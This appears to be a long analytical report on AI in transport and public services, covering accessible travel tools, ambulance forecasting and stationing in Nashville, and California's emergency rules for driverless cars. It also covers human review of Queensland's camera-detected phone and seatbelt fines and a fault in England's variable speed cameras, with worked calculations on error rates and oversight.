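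AI4CCAM, another European project, studied pedestrians' and cyclists' reactions to approaching automated vehicles in three virtual-reality experiments. According to CCAM, the European partnership for automated mobility, the project also produced five AI models, one of which estimates when someone is likely to cross. UITP, the international association of public transport, reports that participants at the project's final event in November 2025 stressed clear communication, inclusive design and human oversight. Neither account gives any measured benefit for people on the street.

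Researchers could measure the benefit of a signal that a vehicle has detected a pedestrian by showing pedestrians a vehicle with and without the signal and recording when they step out. Some trials should include a false signal, because a pedestrian who trusts it may walk in front of a vehicle that isn't stopping. Blind pedestrians should take part too, since they couldn't see a light on the front of a vehicle.

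### Alerts for blind pedestrians

Blind people may also carry a detector themselves, as an app that warns them of obstacles. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) reports that some blind people gave high priority to detecting barrier posts, tree branches and bicycles, which are quiet. Indoors, they emphasised lifts, which are often hard to find.

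Participants disagreed about whether an app should report a loose hose on the pavement. One considered it a tripping hazard, but two others preferred the app to skip such objects because their canes would find them. A cane gives its user independent evidence about objects on the ground, as a camera does for a control-room operator, so it matters less if the app misses a hose. But a cane gives no warning of a branch at head height. An app should therefore have different alert thresholds for different objects and let people change them, especially as every alert makes it harder to follow traffic by sound.

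### Explaining a traffic forecast without a chart

Research on explanations has mostly left out people who cannot see charts. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users. Of these, 33 used SHAP and 30 used LIME, usually presented as charts. Three studies discussed accessibility, mainly colour blindness, and only one of them included participants who reported a visual impairment.

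The researchers then built a web tool that predicts how many vehicles an hour will pass a road sensor. They designed it around Caroline, an invented traffic manager who has been blind since birth and uses a screen reader, which turns text into speech. The tool explained its forecasts in four ways, with a simple bar chart and a detailed display for each of SHAP and LIME.

Six accessibility experts tried it first. They mainly recommended adding a text description to each explanation. The researchers did this, improved the colour contrast, and let users move through the points of the detailed SHAP chart with a keyboard and hear a sound for each one.

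Ten people with sight loss signed up for an online session in November 2024. Four attended, and one left because of technical difficulties. Of the remaining three, two were completely blind and one had low vision and used a magnifier.

One participant had trouble understanding the detailed SHAP chart, even with the added description. Another struggled with the table in the detailed LIME explanation. The screen reader could read the table, but its meaning was often unclear without seeing the layout of the rows and columns. All three participants agreed that the simple explanations gave a better overall understanding, although the detailed ones contained more information. They preferred short paragraphs or simple points to complex charts, and favoured the detailed LIME version when they wanted more depth.

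The added descriptions solved only part of the problem. The description of the detailed SHAP chart mostly explains how to read the chart, which doesn't help someone who can't see it. The description of the detailed LIME display gives occupancy as "95.54" and speed as "61.67", without units. A more useful text would start with the result: "The forecast is 5,558 vehicles an hour. Occupancy affected it most, about a third more than speed." The listener could then ask for the exact values. Even this would not explain why the factors matter to Caroline's work, and the air traffic controllers had the same complaint about such charts.

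Three people are enough to reveal some problems. If a barrier affects 30% of blind users, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three randomly chosen users will meet it, but if it affects 10%, the chance is only 27%. Developers can fix a problem that only one person finds, even if they don't know how common it is.

Three participants are too few to show what most blind people prefer. Even in a random sample, agreement among all three would be compatible with anywhere from 29% to 100% of blind users sharing their view. These participants were volunteers in a joint session, where they may have influenced one another, and the researchers asked them what Caroline would prefer. The researchers didn't measure whether explanations helped participants make better traffic decisions. Peixoto and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are preliminary and call for studies with more people.

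The preference for short text is still a sensible starting point for other travel tools. A blind passenger can't count dots on a bus app, but a screen reader could read out that there is a 2 in 50 chance of the bus coming in less than 7 minutes.

### How far to trust an accessible route

A route app for wheelchair users has to predict whether every kerb, surface and lift on the way is usable today. An "accessible" label doesn't show how old or how certain the data are. Suppose a route includes 20 dropped kerbs and each record has a 98% chance of still being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A single wrong record can leave the user stuck, so the app should show how likely the whole route is to be usable.

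Users also need to know when the data were last checked, because some data go out of date faster than others. If 1% of kerb records become wrong each month, about 89% will still be right after a year and 79% after two. Roadworks can change a surface overnight, and a lift can fail at any moment. For a lift, the user needs to know when the app last received its status and whether that status came from a sensor, a member of staff or another passenger.

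Wheelchair users also need measurements, such as kerb height, path width and slope steepness. Wheelchairs differ in frame and propulsion, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, so a kerb that stops one user may be easy for another. The app should show an unmeasured kerb as unknown, because treating missing data as "no barrier" could send somebody to a flight of steps.

In an invented example, a user can choose between a 600-metre route with a lift at the far end and a 900-metre route without one. If the lift is out of order, the user has to go back 600 metres and then take the longer route, a total of 2,100 metres. With p as the probability that the lift is working, the short route has the lower expected distance when

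600 × p + 2,100 × (1 − p) < 900,

which means that p must be above 0.8. For someone with a low battery, having to turn back might be as bad as travelling another 1,500 metres. That person should take the short route only if p is above 0.9. When the lift has an 85% chance of working, the app should recommend different routes to these two users.

The app's developer or a local authority can check whether its probabilities are calibrated by visiting a random sample of kerbs and lifts and comparing them with the records. Complaints can't replace these visits, because users will report a lift that turned out to be broken, but someone who avoids a route that the app wrongly shows as blocked may never discover the mistake.

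## Incident and travel-time forecasts for emergency services

An ambulance crew may do better on a slower but more reliable route, just as a wheelchair user may avoid a short route that depends on a lift. Emergency services can also use forecasts to decide where ambulances should wait for calls. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have studied that decision with Nashville's fire department on and off since 2016, mostly in simulations.

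### The chance of arriving in time

Suppose a service aims to reach patients within 8 minutes and the driver can choose between two routes. The first takes 7 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The second takes 7.4 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the chance of arriving within a limit L is

P(on time) = Φ((L − average) / standard deviation),

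where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its average. For the first route, z is (8 − 7)/2 = 0.5, which gives 69%. For the second it is (8 − 7.4)/0.5 = 1.2, which gives 88%. Software that picks the lowest average would choose the first route, and about 310 journeys in 1,000 would be late instead of 115. The late journeys would also be later, by 77 seconds on average instead of 15.

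The better route depends on how much time is left. If the crew has lost a minute and has only 7 left, it has a 50% chance of arriving in time on the first route and a 21% chance on the second. The two routes are equally good when about 7.5 minutes remain. The software therefore needs the time of the call as well as traffic data. It can compare the routes and show the driver only the better one, because a driver has no time to read the kind of uncertainty display that helps bus passengers.

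Real travel times are probably less symmetrical than this, since a blocked road can add ten minutes to a journey, more than an empty road could save. A fixed limit is also crude, because a patient reached ten seconds after it is hardly worse off than one reached ten seconds before, but it is still closer to what crews need than an average.

NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, has built a model that forecasts ambulance speeds in New York traffic. The city's average response time to medical emergencies rose from about 10.4 minutes in 2015 to nearly 13.7 in 2023. Its fire commissioner wants to test strategies on the model before trying them on the streets. Choosing between routes like the two above would also require the model to forecast how much travel times vary.

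### Forecasting incidents

Government Technology's *Data Drives Down Nashville's Emergency Response Times* describes a pattern that the city's fire department had noticed and called the vortex problem. Most of the area's hospitals are downtown, where many incidents also happen. An ambulance from an outlying district takes a patient to a downtown hospital and then goes to another call nearby, so people in its own district wait longer. In later workshops, city officials asked Vanderbilt researchers whether help could arrive sooner without hiring more people, according to the university's *Vanderbilt researchers explore AI technology to help optimize Nashville emergency services* (2022).

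The forecasting software divides the city into squares and estimates how many incidents to expect in each. *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities* (Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that incidents in a square follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate. If 0.1 incidents are expected in a square in the next hour, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. For an earlier Nashville experiment, described in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems* (2020), the researchers trained the forecast on 35,858 incidents from 2018 and tested the resulting decisions on 2,728 from January 2019.

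The team also forecast crashes on Tennessee's interstate highways, which is harder because the crashes are so sparse. In *Learning Incident Prediction Models Over Large Geographical Areas for Emergency Response Systems*, Vazirizade, El Said and colleagues (2021) divided the network into about 5,000 segments and each day into six periods. More than 99% of the resulting combinations of segment and period had no crash. The researchers left out the segments with the fewest crashes and compared their models with the forecast the state's responders already used, which relies on past crash frequencies.

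| Forecast | Accuracy | Detection rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 95.5% | 4.2% | 96.2% |
| Random forest | 95.4% | 30.4% | 79.4% |
| Neural network | 95.0% | 32.6% | 80.8% |

The existing method was the most accurate of the three but missed nearly every crash. However, responders had told the researchers that they mainly needed to know which roads were riskier than others. The existing method's risk map had a correlation of 0.82 with the real distribution of crashes, higher than any learned model's. The learned models' advantage was probably in forecasting when crashes would happen.

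Vazirizade and colleagues then simulated the response to 1,865 crashes. They report that better forecasts cut response times by up to 10%, a figure based on the distance responders travelled. With the state's 10 responders and the existing forecast, an average of 0.54 crashes in each four-hour period had to wait because all the responders were busy. The best combination of forecast and placement rule reduced this to 0.37, while adding five responders reduced it to 0.02 even with the existing forecast. On these figures, better forecasts can make up for only a small part of a staff shortage.

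Some researchers concluded that accuracy was a poor guide to which forecast would save time, and recommended measures such as the F1 score, which combines the detection rate and the false discovery rate. But Pettet, Baxter and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, report that the models with the best F1 scores shortened response times less than some models with worse scores did. An emergency service should therefore compare forecasts by simulating the decisions it would make with them.

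### Where ambulances wait

In the Nashville planner, the nearest free ambulance always goes to a call. Pettet, Baxter and colleagues explain that agencies face legal constraints on which ambulance they send, because the severity of an incident is very hard to judge from a call. The software instead recommends where the other ambulances should wait, so that one is likely to be near the next call.

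Twenty ambulances can occupy 30 waiting places in about 7 × 10^25 ways if each place holds at most one, which is too many to check one by one. The 2021 planner therefore splits the city into regions. One part of the software divides the ambulances among the regions, and another chooses places within each region. A region with four ambulances and six places has only 360 possible arrangements.

To compare them, the software simulated possible sequences of future calls, which took about three minutes per decision. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing*, Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with a learned policy, like the one on Interstate 24, that takes 0.22 seconds per decision. They tested it in a simulation of Nashville with 26 ambulances, 36 waiting places and nine hospitals, using ten 11-day sequences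 of calls.

In the simulation, the new planner shortened average response times by 5 seconds compared with the team's earlier planner when the city had five regions, and by 13 seconds when it had seven. The average response took about 4.8 minutes, so the reductions were roughly 2% and 5%. Leaving ambulances at fixed places, which resembles current practice in Nashville, gave worse results than either planner, so the gain over current practice may be larger. The simulation assumed that crews spent exactly 20 minutes with every patient. Frequent moves would add to vehicle mileage, and Pettet, Baxter and colleagues list mileage limits among the practical constraints that planners still need to include.

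The planner minimises the average response time, which can hide a worse service for some districts. Suppose a city has 900 calls downtown and 100 on the outskirts, and these are the average response times under two invented plans:

| | Downtown | Outskirts | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5.0 min | 7.5 min | 5.25 min |
| Plan B | 4.7 min | 9.0 min | 5.13 min |

Plan B is 7 seconds faster on average, a gain similar to those in the Nashville simulations, but the typical patient on the outskirts now waits longer than 8 minutes. A planner that ranked plans by missed deadlines might well put plan A first, depending on how much response times vary. *Let AEDs Move* (2026), a study of where to place defibrillators, analyses the chance of meeting a response-time target separately from the average distance.

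### What reached live use

Nashville's fire department has tested a planning dashboard, but it does not appear to have started using forecasts to station ambulances in live operations. The dashboard shows managers where incidents are likely at different times. They can add, move or remove stations and vehicles on a map and see the estimated effect on response times. According to Government Technology, the dispatching tools were still experimental then, and managers would first compare the recommendations with their current strategies. Vanderbilt University's *Smart City project gives Nashville data-based planning tools* (2019) says that officials were already allocating resources well. The city's project manager expected the dashboard to help the department justify new stations.

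In March 2025 the researchers received a grant for another planning tool, which is to recommend station locations and staffing levels as Nashville grows. Vanderbilt University's *Tech Studio's inaugural grant supports collaboration between Vanderbilt, Metro Nashville government* leaves incident prediction to "future phases". In New York, the fire department ran software every evening to balance the next day's ambulance patients among hospitals, using predicted journeys and the number of staffed beds, according to Columbia Engineering. Staff had all night to review that plan, while a dispatcher would have to judge a proposed ambulance move between calls.

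If Nashville adopted the stationing planner, dispatchers would still send the nearest ambulance and would mainly have to decide whether to accept each recommended move. Pettet, Baxter and colleagues say it is an open question how to help people interpret and trust such recommendations. A dispatcher may have information that the software lacks, such as that a crew is exhausted or a road has just flooded.

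*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) reports that dispatchers who send specialist medical teams wanted explanations to show the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves to reach the decision. They also rely on audio and sometimes video from the scene, and their reasoning changes when every team is busy. An explanation for moving an ambulance might show which district has lost its cover, how likely a call there is in the next hour, and which district would lose cover as a result of the move. Dispatchers could check each of these against what they know.

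### When records reflect past deployment

Forecasting models are trained on recorded incidents, and those records may depend on where an agency sent people in the past. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 minor incidents a month that are recorded only if a patrol sees them, and each patrol car records ten a month. If the agency starts with six cars in A and four in B, it records 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, although the true numbers are equal. This table shows how many cars each district then gets under three allocation rules.

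| Rule for the next month | Start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share cars in proportion to patrol records | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Move one car to the district with more records | 6 / 4 | 7 / 3 | 8 / 2 | 10 / 0 |
| Share in proportion, adding 50 calls from the public in each district | 6 / 4 | 5.5 / 4.5 | 5.25 / 4.75 | 5.06 / 4.94 |

Under the first rule, the original imbalance never disappears. Under the second, it grows until district B has no patrols and no recorded incidents, which would make it look perfectly safe. Under the third, reports from the public correct the error because they don't depend on where the patrol cars are. Ambulance forecasts should suffer less from this problem than patrol forecasts, since most patients or bystanders call for help themselves. The problem would still affect them if people in a district with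 slow ambulances gave up calling and drove to hospital.

In Nashville, the strongest predictor of a traffic incident was an earlier incident nearby, according to Government Technology. The researchers interpreted this as a cascade, in which one crash leads to others. A junction that is always dangerous, or a road where the authorities record crashes more completely, would produce the same pattern. The interpretation matters because sending an ambulance quickly might stop a cascade but would not make a dangerous junction safer. Pettet, Baxter and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to learn a fair model from unfair historical data without outside intervention. They leave this problem to future research and do not report how large it is in Nashville.

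An agency can guarantee every district some cover, regardless of its incident records. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) uses a map of incidents from 2004 to allocate fire engines among 29 stations in Twente, in the Netherlands. With 39 engines, the three stations with the highest risk get three each, the next four get two each, and the other 22 get one each. An agency can also record who reported each incident and check whether excluding incidents found by its own patrols changes the forecast.

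### An answer for a driver at a junction

Crews already on their way need a different kind of help. In an invented case from Leue and colleagues, an emergency driver called Bob asks a junction's management system for the fastest safe way through and receives a route with live images. They give general requirements for the content, presentation and timing of explanations. We can work out what these mean for Bob by assuming a speed and a distance.

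Suppose Bob is 300 metres from the junction and travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), so he will reach it in 20 seconds. If he takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, he needs 45 metres to stop. He therefore has 17 seconds before it is too late to stop ahead of the junction. If the system takes 3 seconds to return an answer and Bob needs 5 seconds to change lane, he has 9 seconds left to take in the answer while watching the traffic.

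A spoken answer should use only a small part of that time. "Right-hand lane, green on arrival" takes about two seconds to say and tells him which lane to take and what the lights will do. If he looked at the live images for two seconds, he would travel 30 metres without watching the road, so if he has a colleague in the passenger seat, the colleague should check them.

Leue and colleagues acknowledge that a model of the surroundings can't be completely correct. At a junction, the system controls the lights, so their state is certain, but it can only estimate whether a pedestrian will step out. The system should therefore not guarantee a clear road in its answer, and it should attach a warning to any out-of-date images. Any correction has to reach Bob before the last 45 metres, but the reasons for choosing that lane can wait until after the journey.

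Nobody has tested this scenario with drivers. A simulator trial could give crews a correct answer, a wrong one or none, and measure how long they take to cross and how often they nearly collide.

### Ordering driverless cars out of the way

Responders need to be able to move a vehicle that is in their way, but they don't always need to know why it is there. In Northern California, driverless taxis stalled in busy junctions and obstructed emergency vehicles. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) reports that new state rules followed these incidents. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on 28 April 2026.

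California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that local emergency officials can now send manufacturers an electronic instruction that closes an area to their driverless cars. No more cars may enter, and those already inside must leave. The manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the instruction to direct its fleet out. It must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. If its cars violate the closure, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists the emergency-response provisions as in force since 1 July 2026.

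As the DMV words it, the two-minute deadline is for the manufacturer to issue its order, so cars may still be on the street when it expires. A car 600 metres inside the area, moving at 5 metres per second in heavy traffic, needs another two minutes to get out. The total of four minutes is half the time available to a crew with an 8-minute limit. Officials should therefore send the instruction as soon as they know where the incident is, without waiting for a car to block someone. A stalled car can't obey the instruction, so responders would have to use the manual override.

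The rules require companies to report vehicles that become immobilised. To judge whether two minutes is short enough, emergency services would also need to know how long after each instruction the last car left the area.

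## Human review of camera-detected offences in Queensland

In Queensland, Australia, authorities can fine a driver more than A$1,200 after software finds a possible phone or seatbelt offence in a roadside photograph. Drivers don't use this software, and many don't learn that it flagged them until a notice arrives. The main safeguard is that people look at every flagged image before the state issues a fine.

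The Department of Transport and Main Roads first used the cameras, supplied by Acusensus, in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. In 2025 the Queensland Audit Office, the state's independent auditor, examined how the department manages them. Its report, *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence*, gives counts for each stage of the process, so readers can see how much of the work the model does and how much people do.

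### From the photograph to the fine

A machine-learning model checks each photograph for drivers using a phone and for drivers or front-seat passengers not wearing a seatbelt properly. If it finds no possible offence, the system deletes the image, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. The contractor's staff look at the flagged photographs, which software has cropped to hide irrelevant details, and refer possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office. Two people there review each one before the office decides whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court.

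The table shows the Queensland Audit Office's counts for 2024. The last column is calculated from them.

| Who checks | Received | Passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 208.4 million assessments | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Contractor's staff | 2.7 million assessments | 137,000 possible offences | 94.9% |
| Revenue Office | 137,000 possible offences | 114,000 fines | 16.8% |

The 208.4 million assessments cover a smaller number of vehicles, because the model can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt. The 114,000 fines include some that the authorities later withdrew.

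### What the counts show about errors

Only about 4% of the assessments that the model flagged led to a fine. If the reviewers were right, the model's false discovery rate was about 96%, higher than that of the English motorway radar in 2022. That can be acceptable because staff can dismiss a photograph quickly, and the auditors explain that doing so many reviews means more of the model's output is checked while its accuracy improves. One drawback is the loss of privacy, since strangers looked at photographs of the inside of people's cars about 2.6 million times without finding an offence to refer.

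The counts in the table do not show how many offences the model missed. If one in every 1,000 unflagged assessments involved an offence, the model would have missed about 206,000 offences. Counting each fine as one real offence, it would have detected only 36% of all offences. If the figure were one in 100,000, the model would have missed about 2,000 offences and detected 98%.

To find out how many offences the system misses, staff have to check a sample of unflagged images before the system deletes them. The department compares the model's results with human assessments every week, but the auditors don't say whether this comparison includes unflagged images. A small random sample would not give a precise answer. If staff checked 10,000 unflagged assessments and found no offences, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 62,000 missed offences a year. Staff would learn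 more by also sampling images that scored just below the threshold, where missed offences are most likely.

The counts can't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, because measuring that would require a more reliable judgement than the reviewers'. They also leave out offences that the contractor's staff wrongly dismissed, which the Revenue Office never saw.

### What the auditors found

The cameras have an oversight board, executive committees and named people responsible for each risk. The contract sets performance targets, which the department and the contractor review every quarter. The auditors called these arrangements "well positioned" to oversee ethical risks but said the department had not confirmed they were effective.

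Since September 2024, state policy has required a structured ethical risk assessment for each AI system. A year later, the department had not done one for the cameras. It had relied mainly on privacy assessments, such as the one by IIS Partners (2024), which cover only some of the ethical risks. The department also had no list of the AI systems it was using and no department-wide policy for governing them.

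The department accepted the recommendations. It pointed out that the cameras predated the policy, and promised to assess the cameras' ethical risks by the end of 2025 and improve governance across the department by early 2027. WhichCar reported that the transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, defended the existing arrangements as "well-positioned to manage ethical risk". That phrase comes from the audit, but the auditors also said the arrangements needed further assessment.

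The auditors reviewed the department's management and did not assess whether the cameras themselves were ethical.

### What the authority needs

The department needs an error rate for each stage because errors at different stages have different remedies. If the model misses offences, the department may need to lower the threshold or add training images. A reviewer who mistakes wallets for phones may need training or a sharper photograph.

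It also needs to know how often reviewers agree, but a simple percentage can mislead. About 83% of the cases that reach the Revenue Office end in a fine. Two reviewers who each approved 83% of cases at random would agree on 72% of them (0.83² + 0.17²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the reviewers agreed on 90% of cases, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.64, meaning they achieved only 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove them right, because both could mistake the same wallet for a phone.

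To calculate these figures, the department needs a record of the model's version and score, each reviewer's separate decision, how long it took and the reason for any rejection. The department depends on the contractor for much of this, because the contractor owns and manages the cameras and the model and employs the first reviewers. The contract should therefore give the department access to the scores and to a sample of unflagged images, and require notice before the contractor changes the model or its threshold. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the auditors said that the weekly audit results help to retrain the model, so its error rates may change during a contract.

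### What an accused driver needs

A driver who receives a notice needs the photograph, a precise statement of the alleged conduct, and a way to have a person reconsider the decision. Precision matters because many disputes are about what the rule forbids. Queensland fined one woman A$1,251 for a phone lying face down on her lap, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving*. State law forbids drivers from having a phone resting on any part of their body, even if they aren't using it. If the notice said only "phone use", she might waste effort proving her hands were on the wheel.

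Other disputes are about what the photograph shows. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, traffic lawyer Avinash Singh said that cameras in Australia had mistaken wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. Drivers in these disputes need the full-quality image. Singh also complained that drivers cannot check how thorough the human review was.

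Some defences don't appear in the photograph. At the parliamentary briefing, the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who carried a doctor's letter excusing them from wearing a seatbelt. Police officers who stopped them had accepted these letters for years, but after the cameras arrived, drivers had to complete a new certified form. A reviewer who sees only the image can't ask the driver for a letter, so the driver needs a simple way to supply one.

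Many mistaken fines may go uncorrected because going to court is too expensive. Suppose a driver would save a fine of A$1,295 by winning but would pay A$2,000 in costs after losing. Ignoring penalty points, contesting the fine is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 2,000/(2,000 + 1,295), or 61%, so a driver with an even chance would do better to pay. Melablog's *Telefono appeso ad un cordino al collo?* describes a Queensland woman who was fined this amount for having a phone on a cord around her neck. The authorities rejected her written statement, and she was nervous about the cost of a formal appeal.

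For the same reason, authorities should not treat a paid fine as proof of a correct decision. *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* (Lam, 2026) reports that Western Australia, which has a separate camera scheme, issued almost 54,000 seatbelt notices between October 2025 and April 2026. About 3,400 people asked for a review, and the authorities withdrew more than 2,000 of the notices, although staff had looked at every image beforehand. Officials replied that they had withdrawn fewer than 4% of all notices and that most people accepted their fines.

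Both percentages are correct, but neither is an error rate. People with good grounds are more likely to ask for a review, so the 60% success rate overstates how often notices are wrong. But some of the 50,600 people who didn't ask may have had good grounds too. If one in 20 of them did, about 8% of notices should not have stood. Reviewers may also withdraw a notice out of leniency, for example when a child has moved a seatbelt during the journey, even though the camera detected the offence correctly.

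### Why a heat map would not help

For a photograph, a feature attribution is usually a heat map that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the model's score. A heat map over the driver's lap would show where the model detected signs of a phone, but not whether the object was a phone. The driver and the reviewer can judge that better from the photograph itself. The heat map also would not address a medical exemption or the legal meaning of "resting on the body".

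Any explanation the law entitles a driver to should cover the Revenue Office's decision to issue a fine, because the model only selected the image for review. The department wouldn't learn its error rates from heat maps either, because a map of one image doesn't show how often similar images lead to mistakes. Heat maps might help the model's developers discover that it reacts to dark rectangles, but showing them to reviewers could worsen automation bias by drawing attention to the supposed phone and away from the rest of the picture.

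### Does human review make the system safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that human oversight often gives false reassurance, because promising it can make a faulty tool seem acceptable. He would require an agency to justify using a tool, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

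Experiments on automation bias support his concern. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. These participants missed events the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

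Revenue Office reviewers may be at particular risk of approving images too readily, because the model and the contractor's staff have already flagged every image that reaches them, and five in six end in a fine. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would usually match the final decision. The contractor's reviewers refer only about one photograph in 20, so they may instead come to expect no offence.

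Some evidence in this case also counts against Green's view. The Revenue Office declined to issue a fine for about 23,000 possible offences in 2024, so its reviewers were not simply approving everything. According to CarExpert's *Queensland cameras record over 100000 mobile phone and seatbelt offences*, reviewers issue no notice if there is any doubt. Human review prevents many wrong fines, but the number that remain is unknown, and "safe" is too strong a word until somebody measures it.

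*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory with four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. Revenue Office staff can stop a fine, but they may not know a driver's circumstances, and repetitive work can affect their alertness and motivation.

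Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas and did not compare how many errors each approach caught. A camera authority can't skip the easy cases as a teacher might, because every image it approves leads to a fine.

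Defenders of human review can reply that these faults come from how organisations arrange it. Reviewers can do better if they have enough time, work independently and are tested regularly. Queensland could provide enough time at the Revenue Office, where one-minute reviews by two people for each of 137,000 cases would take about 4,600 hours a year, the work of roughly three full-time staff. At the contractor, spending a minute on each of the 2.7 million assessments would take 45,000 hours, so reviewers there are probably under much more pressure to work quickly.

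A second reviewer prevents more wrong fines when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose 25,000 cases that are not offences reach the Revenue Office, each reviewer would wrongly approve 10% of them, and a fine needs both approvals. If their mistakes are independent, the office issues 250 wrong fines. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and always follows it, the office issues 2,500. Even if they decide separately, the real number would probably be somewhere in between, because both would find the same ambiguous photographs hard to judge.

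Seeded test cases are images with known answers that a supervisor mixes into the normal queue. Airports test security staff this way, inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If Queensland added 500 photographs of wallets, glasses cases and similar objects, and a reviewer approved 25 as offences, that reviewer's estimated error rate on such images would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points. The test would add less than 0.4% to the office's workload, but it would need realistic images and a reliable way to prevent them from leading to real fines.

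A measurement of this kind is better evidence than withdrawn fines, as Australian parking enforcement shows. In Adelaide, two staff members check each fine, yet the council withdrew about a quarter of the fines drivers had challenged since June 2024, according to HeadTopics' *Adelaide Council Parking Fines Withdrawn At High Rate Amid Oversight Concerns*. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney warned that the volume of flagged cases could turn review into a "rubber stamp". The council said it withdrew some fines out of leniency, such as for medical emergencies. The data also combine fines from human inspectors and automated vehicles, so they can't settle the dispute.

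Reviewing images also doesn't prevent errors later in the process. In September 2023, Queensland's processing software wrongly applied a rule that doubles penalty points, according to CafeF's *Camera AI giao thông mắc lỗi khó hiểu*. About 2,000 drivers received incorrect notices and 626 lost their licences. The error occurred after the images had been reviewed, so it could have happened even if the model and the reviewers were right about every photograph.

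### The speed-camera fault in England

On some English motorways and major A-roads, cameras enforce variable speed limits. These cameras do not depend on a model to recognise an offence, but they had a fault that a person reviewing the evidence would have struggled to notice. Winn Solicitors' *Faulty Cameras Could See Thousands of Drivers Reprieved* (2025) reports that some cameras kept using the old limit for about 10 seconds after the sign changed. If a sign changed from 40 to 60 miles per hour, a driver doing 58 could obey the sign and still trigger the camera. Trans.INFO reports that the fault also caught drivers who had too little time to slow down after a limit fell.

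National Highways found about 2,650 wrong speed camera activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million on the affected roads, according to the British government's *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* reported that the fault affected 154 of 400 cameras. Not every activation leads to a penalty, so fewer than 2,650 drivers received one because of the fault.

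The English system also had human review, because the police examine the evidence before they decide whether to prosecute. But the recorded speed limit was wrong, so an officer comparing it with the recorded speed would have seen what looked like a clear offence. The officer would have needed separate evidence of what the sign showed, whereas a careful reviewer in Queensland can see that a supposed phone is a wallet.

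That evidence was dashcam footage from a member of the public. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026) reports that Avon and Somerset police alerted National Highways to the problem on 25 January 2025, after an alleged offence on the M5. Tracy Westall, who led an independent review for the government, wrote that the fault might have remained undetected without the footage. *Government Confirms National Speed Camera Glitch* reports that officials did not confirm it as a national problem until 13 October. National Highways announced it publicly on 15 December, almost 11 months after the police alert.

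Random checks would have been a poor way to find the fault. Only about one activation in 2,300 was wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would have had a 36% chance of including one, and the checker would still have needed the sign's records to recognise it. Checking activations within a few seconds of a change in the limit would have been much more efficient. National Highways has since developed a "data check" that it says will prevent wrong prosecutions, according to Highways Magazine. A rule that automatically rejects doubtful activations would work like the prior limits on Interstate 24, and would not depend on a tired reviewer noticing an error.

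The police agreed to refund fines and remove penalty points for drivers affected by the fault, and forces stopped issuing fines from variable cameras while National Highways worked on a solution. Testing after Westall had finished her review revealed another possible fault. National Highways estimated that the circumstances that would cause it had a probability of no more than 0.1%, and the government knew of no case in which it had occurred. Even so, the Home Office revoked the camera's type approval, which had made its data easier to use as evidence in court, and National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility.

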